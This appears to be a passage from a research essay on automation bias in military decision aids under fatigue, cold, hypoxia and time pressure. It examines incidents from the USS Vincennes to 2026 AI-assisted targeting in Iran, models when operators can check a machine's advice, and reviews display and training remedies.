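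Because the advice was wrong about half the time, a skilled participant could safely ignore it. Real aids are usually right, and a long run of good advice can make people less careful. The experiment also tested only commission errors, since participants had no chance to miss something the AI failed to flag.

The cadets were under no physical stress. The survey took a median of 12 minutes and the only pressure was the time limit, so its results are a baseline for young, rested people with military training. Results from the sonar operators who worked through the night, and from the Naval Postgraduate School participants who faced a mock interview, come closer to showing how military people use an aid under strain.

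### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew fired two missiles at the plane about seven minutes later.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team investigated for the Navy and compared the crew's memories with recordings from Aegis, the system that links the ship's radars and weapons. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. But people in the ship's control room reported that it was descending towards them and speeding up. One operator also reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Fogarty's team thought this code probably came from another aircraft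 on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator's equipment was still set to interrogate that spot after the airliner had moved on.

Aegis supplied the aircraft's altitude and code, and the crew had to work out from these what kind of aircraft it was. Even the climb was easy to miss, because operators saw the altitude as a changing number on a small display and had to compare one reading with the next. Kahn and colleagues use the incident as an example of algorithm aversion, but they overstate what Aegis did when they write that it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

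Automation bias explains little of why the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. A crew that believed the altitude readings would have been less likely to fire. The mistaken military code fits automation bias slightly better, since the operator seems to have accepted a genuine reading without checking which aircraft it came from. Overall, though, the crew appear to have expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit that expectation, which Fogarty's report called "scenario fulfillment".

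Fogarty's official investigation team concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship turned sharply and fired its guns. The Navy later began a research programme on decisions under stress. But nobody had measured the crew's stress. The investigators inferred it from the circumstances and partly from the errors themselves, so the case cannot show how much stress contributed. If the investigators were right, a stressed crew can trust its own false picture over a machine's correct data, which Shaw's argument does not predict.

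### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado in the early hours of 23 March, killing both men on board, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

A British board of inquiry examined the first case. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the aircraft was descending towards the battery in a similar way. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

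The crew made a commission error, but whether they relied too much on the machine is less clear. They made a check, and its result supported the wrong label. Their battery also lacked full communications, so they had little access to the wider air picture. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing course would probably have led the software to reclassify it. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had really been a missile.

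Training also pushed the battery's crew towards firing. According to the board, they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their instructors had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Kahn and colleagues say that when procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with an individual's automation bias. The Tornado's crew might have died even if every operator had been willing to question a machine, because the operators had learned that questioning it was dangerous.

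In the second case, the software misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, a battalion officer ordered a crew to ready its launchers while the system was in automatic mode, which allowed it to fire without a further decision. The last human decision was whether to ready the launchers, and nobody had to judge whether the classification was correct.

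The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, later noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. But in the Iraq war, Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of all "missile" labels would have been wrong. A crew that knew only the software's low error rate would have trusted each of those labels far too much.

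The British board did not list fatigue as a contributory factor. The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado near the circadian low, and a US Army general later compared a Patriot crew's day to almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Both points make fatigue plausible, but neither shows that these operators were tired or that rested ones would have held their fire. The Patriot cases are good evidence that military crews can make fatal mistakes by following a machine, but they provide almost no evidence about physical stress.

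### Steering on the USS John S. McCain

Investigators know far more about fatigue on the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that collided with a tanker near Singapore at 5:24 a.m. on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the 14 crew members on watch whose sleep it examined had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24 and were on duty around the circadian low.

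The ship's crew controlled its steering and speed from touchscreens. When the captain saw the helmsman struggling to do both, he ordered a second sailor to take over the speed control. While transferring it, the sailors accidentally moved the steering to the second console too. The helmsman found that the wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. The steering still worked from the second console, which showed that it had control, but nobody noticed this quickly enough.

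The change had also separated the controls for the ship's two propellers. When the second sailor tried to slow down, only one propeller slowed, and the ship turned towards the tanker. The two ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

The crew misunderstood what state a machine was in, an error called mode confusion. This resembles the trouble sleep-deprived people have revising a plan when something unexpected happens. The crew could not have accepted bad advice from a machine, because no machine had recommended anything.

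Even here, the role of fatigue is uncertain. The safety board mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to too little training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design made errors more likely. Some of the bridge crew were on temporary assignment from a ship with different steering controls. A rested crew with the same training and equipment might have made the same mistake.

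### A chatbot's report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that had circulated in the US military the previous spring, during the war with Iran. The report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite this conclusion in the usual format for military intelligence. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, when officials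 looked at the underlying intelligence and found the error.

This account rests on four anonymous sources. CNN got no comment from the Pentagon or Special Operations Command Pacific, and US Central Command did not immediately answer questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

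Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes the incident as apparently a textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that no outsider knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. If the analyst could have opened the manifest and did not, this was over-reliance. The analyst may instead have read the manifest and misunderstood it, or had less information than the officials who later found the mistake.

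Unlike the analyst, the people who received the report saw the finding in a familiar format, which seems to have made it look like ordinary intelligence. If they did not know that a chatbot had produced the finding, they were trusting a colleague, and training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped. CNN also reported that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

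Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

These accounts contain no information about whether the analyst was tired, rushed or under unusual stress. The incident included a failure to verify, but officials working during the same war checked the evidence and stopped the boarding.

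### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

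The best-supported explanation is that the US military was using old information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. The United States had once classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. But the tool was not linked to the official target database, which nobody corrected even though staff reviewed the building several times.

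People could have found the error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images showed separate entrances added by early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The military also has an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for this target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

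The role of AI in the strike on an Iranian primary school is much less certain. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says Pentagon investigators named over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with poor intelligence and outdated images. US officials said some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

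If that report is accurate, staff missed a change at the site partly because they assumed the machine would have alerted them to it, which is an omission error. The report is also the most direct evidence of automation bias in the 2026 cases, because it concerns what staff believed the machine was doing for them.

Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* put less weight on AI and attribute the strike to human error. If reviewers had only the outdated information and did not compare old and new satellite images, they would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. On that account, they made the mistake of trusting a database, as staff had done long before Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials identified the wrong building and military databases did not show that the embassy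 had moved there.

Reports also disagree about what the software did. EconoTimes says that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. The Decoder says that Claude, the language model Anthropic supplies for Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. Depending on which account is right, the staff might have approved the software's proposal without checking it, or they might have chosen the target themselves and expected the software to catch any problem.

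The official findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay since then was due to a need to examine events further, because the failures went back years. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings' release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Lawmakers had asked, among other questions, whether a person had verified the target, according to Military Times.

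Public accounts do not describe the staff's sleep or stress. Fatigue on the opening day could have made a final check less likely, but it could not have caused the older failures, since the analyst's note had gone unseen for more than six years. The people responsible for those failures were working in peacetime, presumably at ordinary desks. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article openly hostile to the Trump administration, reports that investigators also blamed staff cuts. An office with too few people may skip a check even if everyone in it is rested and sceptical.

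### The wider dispute over targeting in Iran

According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven merged radar, satellite, drone and other data into a single picture, picked the unit best placed to attack each target and suggested how to do it. After journalists documented damage to civilian buildings, critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary deaths, and said the problem went far beyond one school.

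The visible damage shows that American strikes hit civilian buildings, but not why. A strike can hit the wrong place because of a bad recommendation, old data, a weapon that misses or a commander who accepts the risk. An essay in Lawfare argues that bad data probably caused the school strike and that AI lets the military act on such data faster and on a larger scale. In that case, AI would have contributed to the harm even if nobody showed automation bias.

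Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This does not show that Maven's users stopped checking its output. Any rise in civilian deaths after the military adopted Maven could also be due to changes in the number of strikes, the choice of targets or the rules for approving them.

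The military usually replies that people remain in charge. According to a moderator at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Both statements can be true. The students in Skitka's study also made every final decision, and many followed a wrong directive when one glance would have shown them the error.

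*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives another interpretation from former officials, who say the systems mostly worked as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of attacks with military success. A leader who makes that mistake chooses a bad strategy, which even perfect checking of each target would not correct.

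Earlier reporting on Gaza shows how hard it is to identify automation bias from outside. Keating repeats a claim by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, although it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think initial reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, some wrong targets resulted from a deliberate policy. An operator following a rule that tolerates one error in ten may act exactly like one who has stopped thinking, so it is impossible to distinguish the two by counting errors.

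### No record from the Arctic or the high mountains

None of these incidents happened in severe cold or thin air. Researchers have tested soldiers' thinking, mood and shooting during winter exercises, but no published study of an Arctic or high-mountain exercise seems to have recorded how soldiers used decision aids.

No public evidence from military operations supports or contradicts Shaw's claim about high-altitude warfare, though armies may hold relevant records that they have not released.

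### Why incidents cannot give a rate

To calculate how often people over-rely on an aid, researchers need to know how many times it gave wrong advice that its users could have checked. Investigators normally see only the cases that ended badly. Nobody opens an inquiry when an officer follows correct advice, and people outside the room may never hear about a mistake that an officer catches. The public learned about the Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN.

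The same gap makes it impossible to calculate the effect of fatigue. Suppose that crews had followed wrong advice in 15 accidents, and that 12 of those crews were exhausted. If exhausted crews had received half of all the wrong advice, they would have been four times as likely as rested crews to follow it into an accident, but if they had received 80 per cent of it, they would have been no more likely to do so.

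Physical state is also hard to reconstruct afterwards. Investigators can ask people when they slept, as they did after the McCain collision, but they can't recover a dead sailor's reaction time or a gunner's blood oxygen at the moment of a decision. They also know the outcome, which can make a reading that was one of dozens on a crowded screen look like an obvious warning.

As systems become more automated, people can account for a larger share of errors without behaving any differently. If machine faults cause 60 accidents and people cause 40, halving the machine faults raises the human share from 40 to 57 per cent. This complicates Keating's description of automation bias, which is partly a tendency for the human share of errors to rise with automation.

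Decision aids could supply some of the missing data, because software can record each recommendation, what the user opened before responding and whether the user accepted it. Fogarty's team could correct the Vincennes crew's memories only because Aegis had kept recordings. To calculate a rate of automation bias, investigators would also have to establish which recommendations were right, including the many that nobody complained about. To study the effects of cold, altitude or lost sleep, they would need a record of the user's condition at the time.

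## When checking is no longer possible

None of the experiments described so far found that stress made people accept wrong advice nearly every time, but some circumstances could. Circumstances force acceptance if even an operator who doubts every recommendation and wants to check each one would end up accepting wrong advice. If this operator would catch the error, the circumstances only encourage acceptance, as a tempting answer on the screen does. A deadline shorter than the quickest check comes much closer to forcing it.

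Operators who accept a system's output because they cannot check or refuse it are not over-relying on it. This might happen when they have too little time or no independent data, when they are physically unable to check, or when rules make refusal impractical.

### Too little time

Shaw imagines an S-400 crew with nine seconds to intercept a track that the software has labelled a cruise missile. The Berlin students took about 20 seconds to check and respond to an alarm. An operator who needs that long can't finish in nine seconds, however sceptical they are.

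The operator can still refuse to fire, but must decide before the deadline without checking the label. The best decision then depends on how bad each mistake would be. If letting a real missile through is nine times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, firing is the better choice whenever the label has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. Even a determined sceptic who accepted that weighting would fire at almost every track labelled hostile, just as a credulous operator would.

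A deadline also matters less if operators were already watching the track before the software labels it. If they have seen it climb along an airline route for five minutes, they have done much of the checking.

### Nothing to check against

Some aids give a label without the reasons for it. Shaw argues that this leaves the operator to choose "blind trust or blind rejection". Checking the raw data may not help if they contain the same error. In one of Shaw's examples, Indian software runs on top of a malfunctioning Russian radar. The software reports high confidence because it treats the faulty signal as real, and an operator who opens the radar feed will see the same false signal.

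But people can also check advice against what they already know. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of an American nuclear launch. According to Shaw, he judged it a false alarm partly because it made no sense to attack with only five missiles. Petrov had expectations about how a nuclear war would start, but an operator looking at one unidentified dot may have no expectations to check the advice against.

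The problem is worse when software has filtered the options. The War on the Rocks essay describes aircraft with minutes of fuel left and an AI that highlights a single building. A sceptical commander can still reject that building, but has too little time to ask the staff what the software left out.

### A body that can't do the checking

Severe hypoxia is the clearest physical example. Time of useful consciousness is how long a person short of oxygen can still take proper action to protect themselves. The FAA's *AC 61-107B* (2013), a guidance circular from the US aviation regulator, gives these averages:

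| Altitude | Time of useful consciousness | After rapid loss of cabin pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 ft (5,500 m) | 20–30 min | 10–15 min |
| 22,000 ft (6,700 m) | 10 min | 5–6 min |
| 25,000 ft (7,600 m) | 3–5 min | 1.5–2.5 min |
| 30,000 ft (9,100 m) | 1–2 min | 30–60 s |
| 35,000 ft (10,700 m) | 30–60 s | 15–30 s |
| 40,000 ft (12,200 m) | 15–20 s | Almost none |

People vary widely around these averages. The figures also overstate the time available for checking, because the FAA warns that performance may suffer immediately. A pilot with 30 seconds of useful consciousness has less than 30 seconds of clear thought, and should spend the first five putting on an oxygen mask.

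People short of oxygen can stay awake well after their time of useful consciousness has run out. In a US Navy table, *Time of Consciousness During Exposure to Various Pressure Altitudes* (Webster and Reynolds, 1946) gives 198 seconds of useful consciousness at 25,000 feet and 483 seconds until unconsciousness. For the nearly five minutes between those two points, a person might still be able to press a button but not to deal with an emergency, let alone work out whether a target label is wrong.

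These figures are a poor guide to mountain troops. The table starts 3,000 feet above the posts that Shaw discusses, and it is for aircrew, who have no time to adapt. The Everest climbers whose general knowledge held up were above 21,000 feet, where, according to the table, an unadapted person would have little more than ten minutes. Aircrew who notice that they are short of oxygen usually recover within seconds by breathing pure oxygen. The FAA considers a slow leak at least as dangerous as a sudden one, since the crew may not notice the slow leak.

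Sleep loss can also briefly stop a person from checking by causing microsleeps, which are episodes of sleep-like brain activity lasting up to 15 seconds. The eyes may stay open, according to the review *Sleepiness as a Local Phenomenon*, so a colleague at the next console might not notice.

In *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent*, Francis-Pester, Manousakis and colleagues (2025) kept 34 people awake for 26 hours and recorded their brain activity during ten-minute reaction tests. Of the 469 microsleeps they counted, 463 came after at least 18 hours awake. Fifteen people had none during those hours, while one young participant had about 127, or roughly 25 per test. The researchers counted only microsleeps longer than three seconds, so this person was asleep for at least an eighth of the time in those tests.

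The average was much lower. Once sleep-deprived, participants aged 21 to 33 had 4.4 microsleeps per test and those aged 50 to 65 had 1.1. If each lasted between three and 15 seconds, the younger group was asleep for 2 to 11 per cent of the time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because shorter microsleeps are common. *Automatically Detected Microsleep Episodes in the Fitness-to-Drive Assessment* found that more than a third of those in a driving simulator lasted less than three seconds. The sleep-deprived drivers in that study had their first microsleep after a median of 1.2 minutes. A microsleep could easily use up an air defence operator's nine seconds, but most operators would be awake for most recommendations.

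Cold slows people's hands but rarely makes them useless. In *Occupational cold stress and rewarming alters skin temperature thresholds* (Chapman, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), 14 people, ten of them soldiers, exercised for about 130 minutes in light clothes and thin gloves at 20, 10 and 0 °C. At intervals, they moved 60 small discs from one board to another. Their dexterity began to fall faster once the skin on their fingers cooled below about 23 °C, whereas other research usually puts marked losses at about 15 °C. They took longer to move the discs but could still do it. An operator whose hands were too numb to open any data would probably struggle to press "accept" as well, and could ask for help with either if a colleague was nearby.

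### Rules that make refusal impractical

Military rules can also discourage people from overruling a machine. Shaw argues that a commander who overrides an AI recommendation and fails may be liable for ignoring intelligence. One who follows a wrong recommendation may also be liable, but can at least say that the system indicated a valid target. Indian doctrine does not settle whether a soldier can be punished for holding fire when the AI recommends firing. The Modern War Institute essay likewise says that the legal and career consequences of a wrong choice strengthen the tendency to defer to the machine.

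These are strong incentives, but the commander can still refuse and accept the consequences. An officer who complies to protect a career may know that the advice is doubtful, so complying isn't necessarily a bias in judgement.

Rules can force operators to accept a machine's decision when nobody can follow them in time. Shaw expects hypersonic missiles to leave less than a minute for the final defence, and to push armies towards systems that fire unless somebody vetoes the launch. If a veto needed a superior's approval and approval took two minutes, no operator who followed the rule could stop a mistaken launch. There seems to be no public example of a unit with such a rule.

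### Three steps to catching an error

To catch wrong advice, an operator has to start a check, finish it in time and recognise the error. The chance of catching it is:

chance of starting × chance of finishing, once started × chance of recognising the error, once finished

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, breaks human actions down in a similar way to estimate how likely they are to fail. Its IDHEAS-ECA method separates detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action and coordination between teams.

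Suppose that an aid makes 500 recommendations, of which ten (2 per cent) are wrong. Suppose also that operators accept any wrong advice they don't catch. The probabilities below are invented.

| Operator | Starts a check | Finishes in time | Recognises the error | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested and unhurried | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Hurried and somewhat impaired | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
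| Unhurried but often skips checks | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

The hurried operator starts as many checks as the rested one but accepts nearly three times as many errors. Most of the increase comes from lack of time. If the chance of finishing a check fell to 0.50 and nothing else changed, about 6.0 errors would get through. If instead only the chance of recognising errors fell, to 0.80, about 3.2 would.

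The operator who skips checks accepts as many errors as the hurried operator, but is the only one of the three who has become complacent.

If moderate impairment at every step lowered all three probabilities to 0.70, the operator would still catch about a third of the errors, so acceptance would not be nearly certain. For 95 per cent of errors to get through, all three would have to fall to about 0.37, or one would have to fall to about 0.06 while the others stayed at 0.90.

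### Which step each stressor affects

The stressors probably affect different steps. The entries for cold and altitude below are inferences, because the experiments behind them did not involve decision aids.

| Condition | Starting a check | Finishing in time | Recognising the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A night awake | Holds or rises after an alarm, but may fall on a quiet watch | Slightly slower, with occasional microsleeps | Uncertain |
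| About 15,000 feet | Probably falls when nothing prompts a check | Little change | May fall if the check relies on memory |
| Loss of cabin pressure above 25,000 feet | Falls towards zero within minutes or seconds | Same | Same |
| Cold | May fall slightly through lapses of attention | Falls as hands get clumsier | Little change if there is enough time |
| Time pressure | May fall | Falls, sometimes to zero | May fall if people look at less of the evidence |
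| Acute stress without a deadline | No clear change | Little change | Uncertain |

*Effects of Mild Hypoxia on Pilot Performances at General Aviation Altitudes* (Nesthus, Rush and Wreggit, 1997) offers some support for the entry on starting checks at altitude. Ten private pilots breathed low-oxygen air while flying a simulator for two hours a day over three days, and ten others breathed normal air. The hypoxic pilots held their altitude and heading about as well as the others, but made more procedural errors while cruising at 10,000 feet and while descending from 10,000 and 12,500 feet. Following a procedure includes remembering steps that the instruments don't prompt, much like deciding to check a plausible label. But the groups were small, and the researchers report no such increase for cruising at 12,500 feet, where the pilots had less oxygen.

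The hypoxic pilots also reported more time pressure. If people at altitude feel rushed, they might skip checks they could have finished.

Of the conditions in the table, only losing cabin pressure at high altitude and having less time than a check takes could plausibly bring a step close to zero for a whole series of recommendations. A shortage of time can also affect people who are warm, rested and at sea level.

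### Paralysis and random rejection

An operator who can't check the system's advice may not accept it either. The FAA lists lethargy among the signs of hypoxia, and a person in a microsleep does nothing. If the system needs permission to fire, the operator's inaction stops it from acting on a wrong recommendation, but also on a correct warning about a real missile. If it fires unless somebody vetoes the launch, it fires in both cases.

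Paralysis can therefore look like deference to the machine. Shaw describes an operator in one of the 2003 Patriot cases who watched the system engage and did nothing. He attributes this to a belief that the machine knew best, but an operator who had frozen would have looked the same.

Severely impaired people may also reject advice erratically. Shaw expects soldiers who use several systems with different false-alarm rates to swing between blind faith and frustrated rejection. Suppose an exhausted operator can no longer tell good advice from bad and rejects three recommendations in ten at random. Of the 500 recommendations in the example, the operator would reject three of the ten wrong ones and 147 of the 490 right ones. These rejections would do more harm than good unless accepting a wrong recommendation was about 50 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

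Acceptance becomes nearly certain only when at least one step in checking is almost impossible and the advice takes effect anyway, either because the system acts unless someone stops it or because following the advice is the better choice. Neither condition requires a bias in judgement. A pilot who has passed the limit of useful consciousness has not trusted the machine too much, and a crew with nine seconds may have weighed the odds correctly. By contrast, a cold, breathless officer at 15,000 feet with a working data feed and a minute to spare may check badly or not at all, but the altitude and cold do not make acceptance inevitable.

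## Designing decision support for people under physical stress

A cold or tired officer with a minute to spare and a working data feed can still catch a machine's mistake. Designers can help by making checks easier to start, quicker to finish and harder to misread. Armed forces can change how they train people, schedule watches and share out decisions. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on rested people, usually students, so how well the remedies would work on a mountain at night is mostly inferred.

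### Put the evidence beside the advice

People skip a larger share of a check when it takes more steps. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, rested students completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to test a diagnosis. They completed 93.1 per cent when they needed three or four readings, and 91.1 per cent when they also had to try a control and watch the effect. Students with the most highly automated aid skipped the most steps in these hardest checks, and most of them opened the readings but did not try the control.

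These drops are small, but the students had warm hands and plenty of time. A designer can shorten the check by showing the few readings that matter next to the recommendation. The gloved operator in the earlier example had one minute for 12 cues and could check only six, because opening the four readings for each cue took ten seconds. If the operator could open all four with one 2.5-second press and read them in two seconds, checking all 12 cues would take 54 seconds.

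Many students followed the wrong diagnosis even after opening all the data they needed, so showing the readings doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice what is wrong with them. Showing each reading beside the value expected if the diagnosis were right would probably help. A student who sees "expected: normal flow" beside a flow far below normal can see the mismatch without having to remember what a leaking valve looks like.

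The main drawback of keeping readings always on the screen is that designers have to decide in advance which ones matter, and a fault they did not foresee may show up in a reading that isn't displayed. The readings also have to come from a different source than the advice, or a broken sensor will make both wrong in the same way. Constant display also means the software can't record whether the operator opened the readings, so investigators lose useful evidence of what was checked.

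### The Navy's displays for decisions under stress

The US Navy built displays of this kind in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which it started in 1990 in response to the Vincennes incident. Researchers who watched experienced officers judge unknown aircraft found that the officers mostly matched what they saw to familiar patterns or built a story that explained it, and seldom compared a list of options.

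The prototype display supported both habits. It graphed each aircraft's recent course and altitude, so an officer could see whether the aircraft was climbing without comparing successive numbers, as the Vincennes crew had to. Another panel listed the evidence for and against each explanation of a track, and the assumptions each explanation required. This gave an officer who expected an attack a reason to look at the readings that did not fit that expectation.

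In simulated missions, experienced officers picked out more of the important contacts and took more of the required defensive actions on time with the prototype than with standard displays alone. They also spent less time asking their teams to clarify basic facts about a track. This is better evidence than most because the participants were the people who would do the job. But the tests involved few crews and created stress through ambiguous tracks and a fast pace, not through cold or lost sleep. They also measured how well officers handled the situation overall, not how often they accepted wrong advice.

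### Show how reliable the aid is now

An operator who knows only an aid's advertised accuracy may defer to it in snow or haze, when it is least accurate. If a display showed the aid's accuracy in current conditions, the operator would know when to overrule it, and a hypoxic operator would not have to remember the aid's past mistakes.

The best evidence for such displays comes from flying. In a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Those who saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to switch to a different response when their first proved wrong. The sonar operators who worked through the night had no such display. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* explains that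 the circles on their screens came with no information about how or why the system had drawn them, so operators had to judge its reliability from experience.

The aid's accuracy in unusual conditions is hard to measure. If it labelled only ten tracks in snow during testing and got six right, its true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. Showing a tired reader "60 per cent" without that range would suggest false precision, so a display that said "barely tested in snow" would be more useful than one that gave a number.

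### Explaining the advice

Many proposals for safer decision aids, including Shaw's, call for the machine to explain its advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 193 people, mostly students, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). In each of 120 missions, participants had up to a minute to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. An aid called the Recommender weighed travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot each vehicle, then proposed one as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

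All participants saw the aid's scores for the two vehicles. Half also saw which hazards on the route the aid had counted and how much each had raised or lowered a score. They could compare this with the map and notice, for instance, that the aid had left out a thunderstorm. The aid was fully right in 65 per cent of missions for some participants and 90 per cent for others. The experimenters described these aids as "reasonably" and "highly" reliable without giving the figures.

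| Measure | Scores only | Scores and workings |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted and its data judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrong advice accepted from the 90 per cent reliable aid | 33% | 35% |

The fuller explanation made people faster and better at using correct advice, and the gain was larger with the less reliable aid. It did not stop people from accepting wrong advice from the more reliable aid. Among people who saw the fuller explanation, those using the aid that was 90 per cent reliable accepted 35 per cent of its wrong plans, compared with 24 per cent for those using the aid that was 65 per cent reliable (two-sided p ≈ 0.04). Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked less closely at the explanation when they expected the aid to be right, but they did not track where people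 looked.

To be counted as accepting right advice, participants had to choose the right plan and say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who accepted a good plan but missed a harmless error in the data failed this measure. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better error spotting rather than less disuse. The figures for wrong advice are rough, because the more reliable aid gave faulty information in only about 12 missions per person and proposed the wrong plan in only some of those.

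The speed is encouraging for stressed users. The researchers attribute it to using symbols and bars instead of the text used in earlier studies. But these participants were rested, and they learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, which operators in the field seldom find out. An officer who hasn't slept may not read the explanation at all. Explanations also seem to do more to keep people from rejecting a mediocre aid's good advice than to keep them from trusting a good aid's rare mistakes, which are Shaw's main concern.

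### Alarms and buttons

Tired people do much better when they are prompted to look. A loud, conspicuous alarm helps people who would otherwise fail to start a check, and the alarm in AutoCAMS may be one reason the sleepless Berlin students checked so well. The drawback is false alarms. If a watchkeeper meets one real problem in 100 hours and the alarm goes off without cause every five hours, about 20 of every 21 alarms will be false. People who get used to that respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

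An alarm can also fail to sound, and people who have come to rely on it may miss the problem because they have stopped looking. One remedy is a prompt that does not depend on the machine detecting anything, such as a request every 15 minutes to confirm three readings. Prompts should be especially useful at altitude, where people seem able to check what they are told to check but may not think to do it themselves. However, prompts take time on every quiet watch, and a bored operator can learn to answer them without looking at the readings.

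Cold hands need larger, more widely spaced controls, and the American military design standard MIL-STD-1472 already gives separate dimensions for gloved hands. Fewer buttons fit on a screen when they are larger. The most important requirement for limiting automation bias is that checking a recommendation should not take many more presses than accepting it. An aid is badly designed if a gloved operator can approve a target with one large button but needs a stylus to open the image behind it, even if each control meets the standard. Physical controls may be easier to use by feel than a flat screen. After the McCain collision, the US Navy decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

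### How much to automate

More automation protects routine work. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students whose aid also carried out the repair identified faults in 20.9 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds for those with the two less automated aids. They also let oxygen stay outside its limits for less time. This kind of help is worth having after a night awake, but only while the aid works. When it stopped, the Berlin students who had relied on it most were slow to diagnose faults by hand.

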